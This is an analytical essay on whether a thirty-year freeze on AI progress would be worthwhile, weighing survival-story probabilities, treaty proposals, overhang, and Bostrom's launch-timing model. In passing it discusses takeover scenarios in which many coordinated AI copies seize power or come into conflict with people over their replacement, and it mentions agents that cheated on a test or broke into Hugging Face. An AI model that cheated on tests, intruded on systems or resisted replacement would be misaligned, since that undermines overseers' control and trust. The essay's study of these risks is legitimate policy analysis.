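The three philosophers look a few thousand years ahead. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world where AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

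Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to the sceptic, who usually dismisses stories about how AI could kill everyone as speculative. They ask her to say which survival story she believes and to defend it, since survival stories may be just as speculative. This demand is fair if there is already a good case for the second premise. We don't need a survival story for dishwashers, because there is no good argument that powerful dishwashers would destroy humanity. The demand also has less force against someone who asks only about a freeze, because the thought experiment already assumes a survival story very much like a technical plateau.

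### The chance that every story fails

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the layers before it have failed. The chance of doom is then

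(1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

One of their examples is an "alignment fan". She gives a technical plateau a 10% chance. If that fails, she gives a ban 20%. If there is no ban either, she thinks alignment has a 50% chance, and if alignment fails too, she gives oversight 40%. Her chance of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%. Other people's figures lead to very different results:

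| Person | t | c | a | o | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable because of the difficulties each story faces, and they put the risk at 5% or more. To put it below 5%, even someone who thinks one of the two plateaus is 80% likely to happen must also think that alignment or oversight would be more than 75% likely to work if neither did, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

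If a technical plateau is certain, t is 1 and the formula gives a zero chance of doom, whatever the other figures are. This result supports the sceptic, but only because of how Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau.

### A plateau that is safe by definition

By "extremely powerful" AI, Cappelen and colleagues mean AI with the capabilities it would need to threaten humanity's survival. In their technical plateau, AI never reaches that level. They interpret this strongly, so a plateau rules out both rogue AI that could destroy humanity and AI that would let terrorists do so. It is therefore true by definition that humanity would survive such a plateau, but the definition doesn't establish whether AI in an actual standstill would be below that level.

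In ordinary usage, AI progress can plateau at any level, including one at which AI is already dangerous enough to destroy humanity. The philosophers use "plateau" only for progress that stops below that level, so a freeze in December 2026 would count only if AI were not yet that dangerous. They don't try to settle whether it would be, and their formula can't settle it because it takes the answer as an input. The sceptic therefore can't cite their model as evidence that present AI is harmless, and has to examine the biological, digital and social dangers one by one.

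The evidence on those dangers suggests that present AI is probably below the line. Even a successful biological attack would be unlikely to end humanity, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from overpowering anyone. But Anthropic has become less certain about whether its models can help experts make new weapons, and nobody has tested what the models could do after thirty years of wider use. Someone who accepts all this might put the chance that present AI is above the line at a few per cent.

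How one classifies a disaster also affects what counts as safe. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider a weak AI system that strengthens an already very powerful terrorist group just enough for it to threaten humanity. They say that one could class this as destruction by something other than AI, and that their estimates could accommodate either choice. That may be true for their purposes, but in a freeze, small additions to existing dangers are most of what AI could contribute to a catastrophe, so classing them all as terrorism would make AI look safer than it is.

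A thirty-year freeze is also far shorter than the few thousand years that a survival story has to cover. Cappelen and colleagues mention two reasons to expect a plateau. Larger language models may never learn to plan, and developers may run out of human writing to train them on. They answer that these reasons may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia, much as Byrnes did when he predicted that other methods would replace language models. Their answer leaves open a plateau lasting decades. If a strong plateau did occur, they think safety researchers should turn to less dramatic problems, such as misinformation, malfunctioning AI systems, and people growing feeble through reliance on machines.

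### Millions of human-level systems

Cappelen and colleagues think AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity without reaching superintelligence. They imagine that AI companies build AGI within a few decades, and that people then put millions of human-level systems in control of weapons and large parts of the economy. Strategic competition between people and these systems could destroy humanity. They call this "supernumerosity" because the danger comes from the number of systems and their position in society.

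To take power, no single AI system would have to be cleverer than a competent general or banker. Soldiers of ordinary intelligence have overthrown many governments because they had weapons and acted together. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than soldiers do, and a society that depended on them for food and electricity couldn't simply switch them off.

A freeze would leave part of this route open. As computing became cheaper, people could run many more copies and put them in charge of almost anything without a technical breakthrough. The copies would mainly lack human-level ability. The best models of December 2026 surpass most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they still fail more than half of ordinary freelance projects, and groups of them often do worse than one alone. A million copies would therefore be much less formidable than a million capable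 people with a common purpose. They would also have to pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, whereas the worst incidents so far came from agents trying to cheat on a test.

The scenario is closer to present AI than superintelligence is, so whether a freeze prevents it depends more on when the freeze begins. A freeze in 2023 would have ruled it out almost completely, but one that began after another year or two of rapid progress might not.

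In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc questions whether conflict between people and AI systems would end in destruction. States also have conflicting goals, seek power and favour some people over others, yet nobody takes this alone as proof that they will destroy humanity. Showing that they will requires describing a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of particular leaders. Cappelen and colleagues sympathise, but reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires rivals of roughly comparable strength. People might not be able to deter an AI far more powerful than they are.

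That reply is good for superintelligence but poor for human-level systems, which people could deter as long as they kept control of some weapons and power stations. The philosophers' other reply is that states might well cause extinction over thousands of years, but this matters little over thirty years. They also suggest that AI systems may come into conflict with people because developers keep destroying them and replacing them with better models, but in a freeze there would be no better models to replace them with.

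### Grossi on the numbers

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that anyone can put reliable figures into the formula. He starts with the moderate optimist, who knows nothing about the four layers and gives each a 50% chance of success. But people will probably use AI to oversee AI, and those methods work only if some of the AI is aligned. If half the chance of successful oversight depends on such methods, oversight has only a 25% chance of success once alignment has failed, and the chance of doom rises from 6.25% to about 9.4% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75). If a ban also counts as a crude method of oversight, the figure rises to 10.4%.

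Unknown survival stories, by contrast, lower the estimated probability of doom. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth layer for "something else saves us" and gives it 50%, doom falls to 3.1%. If she then learns that the fifth layer consists of four separate stories and gives each 50%, doom falls to 0.39%. A person who knows nothing can therefore arrive at 10.4% or 0.39%, depending on how she divides up the possibilities. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number, or even a range.

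This objection is strong against figures that come from ignorance, as the 50% estimates do. It is weaker against someone who has evidence about a particular layer. Cappelen and colleagues don't discuss Grossi in their December 2025 replies to critics, but they answer a similar point from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argued that their method overestimates the risk because it leaves out some ways of surviving. They agree that the method gives an upper bound on the risk, but think the overestimate is small. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you have listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The comparison overstates how complete their list is, because people know from repeated experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has any experience of surviving extremely powerful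 AI.

### Vredenburgh on slow damage

The formula treats a technical plateau as the end of the danger. In the objection most relevant to a freeze, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that this is right only if the danger is a single decisive event. If AI instead weakens society gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a plateau doesn't remove the risk, because people can keep installing the same interconnected, poorly safeguarded systems in more places.

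Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank in difficulty could borrow from the others, nothing went badly wrong and regulators saw no reason to intervene. Then reserves fell so low that one shock could bring down the whole system. Central banks now run stress tests to work out how a bank would fare in a sudden crisis. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

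She also explains why caution might come too late. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that a decision-maker should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If an official considers one AI system at a time, each adds a tiny risk and a clear benefit, so the principle never requires her to stop, but if she considers them all together, it may require her to stop immediately. The principle doesn't determine which approach she should take. A freeze would remove this problem for the development of more capable AI but not for deployment, since a country could still hand its hospitals and power grid to AI one building at a time.

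Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include slow damage because it covers such a long period. They say that if fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a technical plateau, since the systems would have been powerful enough to cause it. On the precautionary principle, they answer that an ideal decision-maker would notice that each year of AI development makes the next harder to stop, and would count that against further development.

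Their first reply preserves the formula but makes a plateau almost impossible to recognise. Researchers could observe that AI had stopped improving, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped at a safe level until centuries had passed without a collapse. So in practice, Vredenburgh is right that a standstill in the technology doesn't by itself show that the danger has stopped growing.

### How a ban might begin

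One advantage of a ban over a technical plateau is that people could choose the level at which AI stops. Cappelen and colleagues see three ways the world might agree to a ban. Governments might be convinced by argument, as they eventually were about slavery. AI systems might persuade people that further progress is too dangerous. Or an accident might frighten everyone into acting.

They find the accident route fairly promising. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear power stations much harder to build. But cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and neither has led to a ban. To lead to a ban, an AI accident would have to be large and clearly caused by AI, and people would have to believe that no simple repair could have prevented it. AI was clearly the cause of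 the incidents of July 2026, but they didn't meet the other two conditions, because nobody died and both companies could point to mistakes they were able to correct.

A ban that follows a serious accident may not make AI safe, because it stops AI at a level that has just caused such an accident. If governments banned only further progress, the systems responsible might stay in use.

Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means using accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban. They point out that preventing small accidents can have a hidden drawback, because a public that never sees any harm may allow AI to grow until it is too late. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who permits accidents to win support uses the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents or letting them happen. Campaigners also have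 little to use when damage is slow, because it produces no accident until the system is about to collapse.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, would rather use anger about lost jobs to build support for a ban, because companies can't dismiss job losses as a glitch. They think workers will unite only if the losses come fast, so they consider supporting rapid automation in the short run, which they admit is "ethically dubious". Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would work. The Luddites failed to stop the textile machines, and the best example offered of a lasting ban is New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence on China.

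### An agreement to stop training and keep the products

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a detailed plan for a halt that could last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI progress in two ways.

The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and supervision, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce this, governments would find the existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

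The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it necessary, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The trend can't last for thirty years, since by then training the same model would take less than a second on a phone, but a few years of it would be enough to ruin the agreement.

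Scher and colleagues say that the agreement preserves "access to current, safe AI applications", and they make exceptions for new specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Some models from 2025 took more computing to train than their 10²⁴ limit allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could go on using these models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

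Scher and colleagues would let the public keep the AI it already has. This is a considerable concession to the sceptic, because few people are more worried about AI. Their paper opens with the view of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built by anything like current methods would cause human extinction. But they think humanity could probably survive even the misuse of more advanced AI, including new biological weapons. They most fear AI that can permanently take power from people, and they don't think it exists yet.

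The concession may be partly political, though, because a treaty that took away everyone's chatbot would have few supporters, and Scher and colleagues describe their plan as a balance of costs and benefits. The plan also dates from November 2025. They warn that if developers train a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, or which could do a substantial part of AI research, governments will have to control how people use AI as well as what they train. Some models may have met the research condition by December 2026, so a halt that began now might have to restrict existing AI.

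Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had years of success, and they suggest that governments might first want to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. These harms continue in a standstill, and people at MIRI see the halt as time to work on them.

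### Chips and ideas that pile up

A common objection to a halt is that it creates an overhang, a gap between the AI people have and the much more capable AI they could quickly build. While nobody trains larger models, factories keep making better chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the halt ends, developers use all the new chips and ideas at once, and society faces many years of progress in a few months.

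The size of the gap depends on what the halt covers. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year for chips and Scher and colleagues' threefold a year for algorithms, the same money would go much further after a five-year halt:

| What keeps improving | How much further the money goes after five years |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | About 1,800 times |
| Chips only | About 7 times |
| Neither | No further |

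A halt doesn't lead to more powerful AI than there would have been without one, because developers would have made the same gains or larger ones anyway. The problem with an overhang is that progress comes suddenly, so people can't discover the faults of the intermediate models before they encounter the strongest one.

Sterri and Skjelbred describe a version of this danger in which governments ban the deployment of AI but not research. Investors would keep funding better systems while working to overturn the ban. When the ban ended, companies would release very capable models that nobody had tested in ordinary use, and far more people would lose their jobs at once than if automation had been gradual.

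The MIRI researchers propose nearly the reverse, letting people go on using AI but stopping the research. If the ban on research works, it removes the larger of the two factors in the table. Chips would still accumulate, because companies would need them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to build superintelligence quickly. Building it might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories, but people would have to give up much of the AI they already use. The researchers accept some overhang to avoid that loss.

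The rest of the reply is that an overhang leads to a sudden jump in capability only if developers are free to use it all at once. Scher and colleagues want a single monitored project to resume progress cautiously. It could build a slightly better model, study it for a year and then build the next. The main danger is therefore that the halt collapses, which could happen if a country cheated or if leaders came to fear a secret project so much that they abandoned the agreement and raced. A technical plateau would be worse in this respect, since nobody could decide when it ended or how fast progress resumed.

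Grossi adds that a failed ban can leave people less able to control AI than if they had never imposed one. He argues that after the nuclear accidents, research funding dried up and engineers were slow to develop safer reactors, so the world still relies on old designs. If a ban also deprived AI safety research of funding while AI somehow kept improving itself, people would have to oversee a powerful system using outdated methods. He also suggests that such a system might see humanity as a threat because people had tried to prevent it from existing.

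The value of a temporary halt therefore depends on how people use the time. Suppose AI will eventually become extremely powerful, and alignment and oversight would each have a 50% chance of working without a halt. If doom requires both to fail, its chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If research during the halt raised each chance of success to 70%, the chance of doom would fall to 9%. If neglect lowered each to 40%, it would rise to 36%. These invented figures illustrate why a halt does little good unless people keep funding safety research while the danger seems remote.

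### Waits of 60 to 90 days

By late 2026 the heads of AI companies were also talking about slowing down, but they meant something much milder than a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and slower progress overall. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, including saving people who would die if it were delayed, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

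The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a new and significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. The company could still sell the model to the public and continue its research with the previous model. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, he said that "progress will still seem fast". People would keep getting more capable AI under his plan, so none of the conclusions about a freeze would apply.

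Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model to estimate how much time the waits would gain. If companies applied them to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued throughout, he thinks it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The company has also delayed one large training run by six weeks, which he expects to gain only two or three days because its other research continues.

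Lifland welcomes the waits as practice but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September essay to telling someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon to slow down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

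Amodei can reasonably reject the demand that he stop alone, since his competitors would carry on. The length of the waits is harder to defend by his own standard. He has said that one or two extra years of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland estimates that the waits would gain less than half a year. The rest would have to come from the agency using its power to extend the waits, or from the slower general pace Amodei has called for.

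## Deaths and disasters that a standstill would not prevent

Amodei opposes a pause partly because people would die waiting for better medicine. Anyone who favours a thirty-year freeze needs an answer to this objection, even if existing AI turns out to be harmless. Over those three decades, people would keep dying of cancer and old age and countries would keep their nuclear weapons, when more capable AI might have helped with both problems.

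### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to make people afraid of AI, rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette avoids the danger, but about 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

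Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. The chance of dying on any particular day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health. Sensible patients sometimes choose the operation and sometimes wait for a better surgeon.

At the current rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year freeze. The freeze would be responsible only for the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, which might be most of them or none.

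In the paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations to later work, along with questions he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds. He therefore asks when the arrival of superintelligence would be best for people alive today, assuming they want only to live long and well.

In his simplest case, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he gives the average person about 40 more years, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, which is typical of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills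 everyone, it raises expected lifespan when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a 95% chance of extinction would leave an average of 70 years, because one chance in twenty of living 1,400 years is worth more, on average, than 40 years for certain.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each later year twice as good, the limit would be 67%. Bostrom calls 1,400 conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he assumes that it could stop ageing and that everyone would get the treatment, and both assumptions could easily be wrong.

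### How long to wait

People can also launch later, once safety research has made a catastrophe less likely. The price of waiting is that some of them die first. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400). Let p be the risk of catastrophe if people launched today, and r the rate at which research reduces it. (If research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

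(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When the result is negative, people should launch immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

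Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary because the work is soon done.

Bostrom's formula also implies that another year of waiting is worthwhile only as long as the reduction in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the deaths before the launch. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the chance that everyone dies has fallen to about 19%, whatever it was at the start. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch and had their 1,400 years.

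He tests how the answer changes if people care less about years that are further away. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the distant centuries count for little, so waiting looks better. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for a starting risk of 50%. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, people who discount the future want it sooner, and the best wait for a starting risk of 50% falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years.

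People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which makes a life 35 times as long worth only about 14 times as much. In the now-or-never case, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. If the longer life were worth only twice as much, the limit would be 50%, so the conclusion holds if people are mildly cautious but not if they are very cautious.

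The model's assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year matters more than any of these adjustments. It produces the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but real deaths come mostly in old age. With 170,000 deaths a day among a little over 8 billion people, the actual death rate is less than 0.8% a year, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. At a death rate of 0.8%, a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting about eleven years instead of eight months, and people would launch only when the risk had fallen to about 6%.

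The assumed death rate also makes a large difference for a thirty-year freeze. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it every year, launching today gives an expected 1,120 more years of life. In Bostrom's model, waiting thirty years reduces this to about 680, because more than half of the people now alive die before the launch. At present death rates, only about a quarter of them would die, and the figure would be roughly 1,070. The freeze would then shorten the average person's expected lifespan by about 5% instead of about 40%.

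That average covers generations whose interests conflict. Hardly anyone who is 80 today would outlive a thirty-year freeze, while nearly every ten-year-old would. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving priority to the worst off should mean launching sooner.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly towards AGI, then pause briefly before they deploy it widely. Until AGI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects safety research to progress very fast for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, followed by diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios the best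 pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

He would also let the length of the pause depend on safety tests, so that the system launches early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This requires decision-makers willing to act on a bad result.

On this view, a freeze that began in December 2026 would be badly timed, because researchers would spend thirty years studying systems that might differ greatly from the dangerous ones. But Amodei thinks they could learn an enormous amount from current models in one or two extra years. The two views may not disagree much, since researchers could learn a lot in the first two years and little by the twentieth.

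Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, if governments exempted national security, AI work could move from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and more interest in destructive uses. A temporary halt could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they will always have a personal reason to wait a little longer. A freeze planned for thirty years might therefore last much longer, especially under a treaty that stopped development everywhere.

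### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. This doesn't satisfy Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI and was shocked by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Häggström expects readers to conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can answer objections by saying that he only worked out what follows from one moral view.

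The charge is only partly fair. The paper's subtitle mentions "existing people", the abstract and conclusion state the restriction, and philosophers often examine one view at a time. But readers are likely to remember the surgery analogy better than the restriction, and the analogy is misleading on its own.

Häggström's main complaint is about future generations. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the enormous number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in present decisions. If a failed launch killed everyone, none of those future people would exist.

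The best time to launch is much later if people care only about whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths then no longer count against waiting, and the only reason to hurry is the chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this chance against the risk from AI. If other catastrophes have a chance h of destroying humanity each year, and research reduces the AI risk at a yearly rate r, the best time to launch is when the remaining AI risk has fallen to h/(h + r). With h at 0.1% and research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, that is about 0.9%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's calculation. A thirty-year delay would be almost exactly right, as long as safety research could keep up that pace without more capable systems to study.

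Most people's views probably lie somewhere between these two. They care more about themselves and their families than about strangers in the year 3000, but they don't want humanity to end with them. Bostrom thinks the wishes people have for each other's sake roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren and they might want an earlier one for her. But that reasoning covers only people who are alive now, and not the wish that there should still be people in a thousand years.

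Häggström also doubts that ordinary people value extreme longevity nearly as much as the model assumes. He thinks that if most people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, but people do turn down much better gambles than those that are worth taking under the model.

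The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient accepts a risk to himself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence imposes one on everybody. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to a launch, but he doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A freeze raises the same problem, because a woman dying of a disease that superintelligence might have cured hasn't agreed to the delay either. A majority vote would overrule someone in both cases, though only a failed launch would kill the people who voted against it.

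In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. Almost nobody would accept this. An average lifespan doesn't account for whether it is permissible to kill some people to benefit others, which most people think matters a great deal.

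### Standing still at a dangerous level of technology

The 29-year answer assumes that the danger from everything except AI is small. A second argument against standing still is that this danger will eventually make destruction certain if it never falls. Aschenbrenner summarised this argument in *The Risks of Stagnation* as "it is stagnation that is risky". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop it mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

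In their first model, the yearly chance that humanity destroys itself depends only on its level of technology. Some inventions, such as engineered viruses, raise that chance, and others, such as vaccines, lower it. If technology stops for good, the yearly chance stays constant, as with any state risk. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance is 3% over thirty years, 63% over a thousand and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. Humanity can hope for a very long future only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If better technology will bring that about, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level.

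Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning to the world of 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe might have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the Cold War standoffs again. If it repeated the century often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

This doesn't explain why technology should ever make the world safer, when nuclear weapons and biotechnology seem to have done the reverse. Their second model therefore adds spending on safety. Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and x the share of that amount they do consume. They give up the rest to reduce risk, either by paying for protection or by forgoing profitable but dangerous products. The yearly risk is

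δ × A^α × x^β

where δ is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β how much it helps to give up consumption. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2. If A doubles and people spend in the same proportions as before, the risk doubles. But if they keep their old standard of living and put all the new wealth into safety, x halves, and the risk becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was.

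Whether people would choose to give up consumption for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. A family's second car adds less to its happiness than the first, while survival becomes more valuable as life improves. If this effect is strong enough, a rich society gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the yearly risk first rises and then falls. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the change as a "pivot to safety". If the effect is too weak, the risk never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

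In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, existential risk is now about 0.1% a year and will rise for about 25 more years before it declines, and humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is about 65%. They calculate that a sudden leap forward of ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, a thirty-year freeze of all technology would add thirty years of 0.1% annual risk and lower the chance to about 63%.

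A loss of two percentage points is large when humanity's survival is at stake, but it is far smaller than one might expect from Aschenbrenner's claim, in the original 2020 version of the research, that even short-term stagnation "could substantially curtail the future of humanity". The statement that stagnation makes catastrophe certain applies only if stagnation lasts forever. A thirty-year freeze postpones the safer period by thirty years, and building superintelligence to avoid that delay would be worth the risk only if its chance of destroying humanity were less than about 3%.

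A capability freeze would probably do less harm than that, because it stops only one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together, but they note that governments can often treat them separately. Supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Whether holding back AI makes sense depends on whether AI mostly reduces risk, as vaccines do, or mostly adds to it, as that pathogen research does.

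The case against stagnation also depends on where the danger comes from. The models described so far concern state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risks, which come from inventing a technology, and find that complete stagnation is the safest path for risks of this kind. If the main danger of superintelligence comes from building it, their case against stagnation is weakest for superintelligence, the technology that people most often propose to stop.

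A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2020 version of the paper, made a similar point, suggesting that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the yearly risk would at first drop to nearly zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. This underestimates the risk, since countries would still have their nuclear weapons. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if even one risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises the risk is typically above zero. That is a good argument against stopping all growth, but it doesn't show which technologies should grow.

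### Whether the dangerous period would end

The case for growth depends on humanity passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when risk is high but will fall to a very low level if people survive long enough. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that there is little support for this. People who believe the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will keep rising.

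Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds such hopes vague and examines a more definite one, that countries will learn to act together. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad grants that this increase in concern would be welcome, but thinks it could not reduce the risk nearly enough.

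He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, though he has several doubts about it. One is that the 2020 version treated consumption as the source of danger. That fits climate change, but the people most worried about extinction usually fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made technology the source of danger in their model, and they believe the current version withstands his criticism.

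Thorstad's other doubts are harder to answer. One is that spending on safety doesn't always make people safer. For example, a country with the technology needed to push a large asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, perhaps by accident while mining the asteroid. Some of the people who worry most about extinction therefore oppose developing the technology.

The model also assumes that societies choose their safety spending sensibly. But a country that pays to reduce a global risk gets only a small part of the benefit, so each would rather let others pay. Carl Shulman's main criticism of the 2020 version, as quoted by a reader under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that it treats policy as if all of humanity had made a single decision. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. The assumption is less demanding than it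 sounds, because the model allows its planner to care very little about the distant future, but it still requires someone to plan for the whole world.

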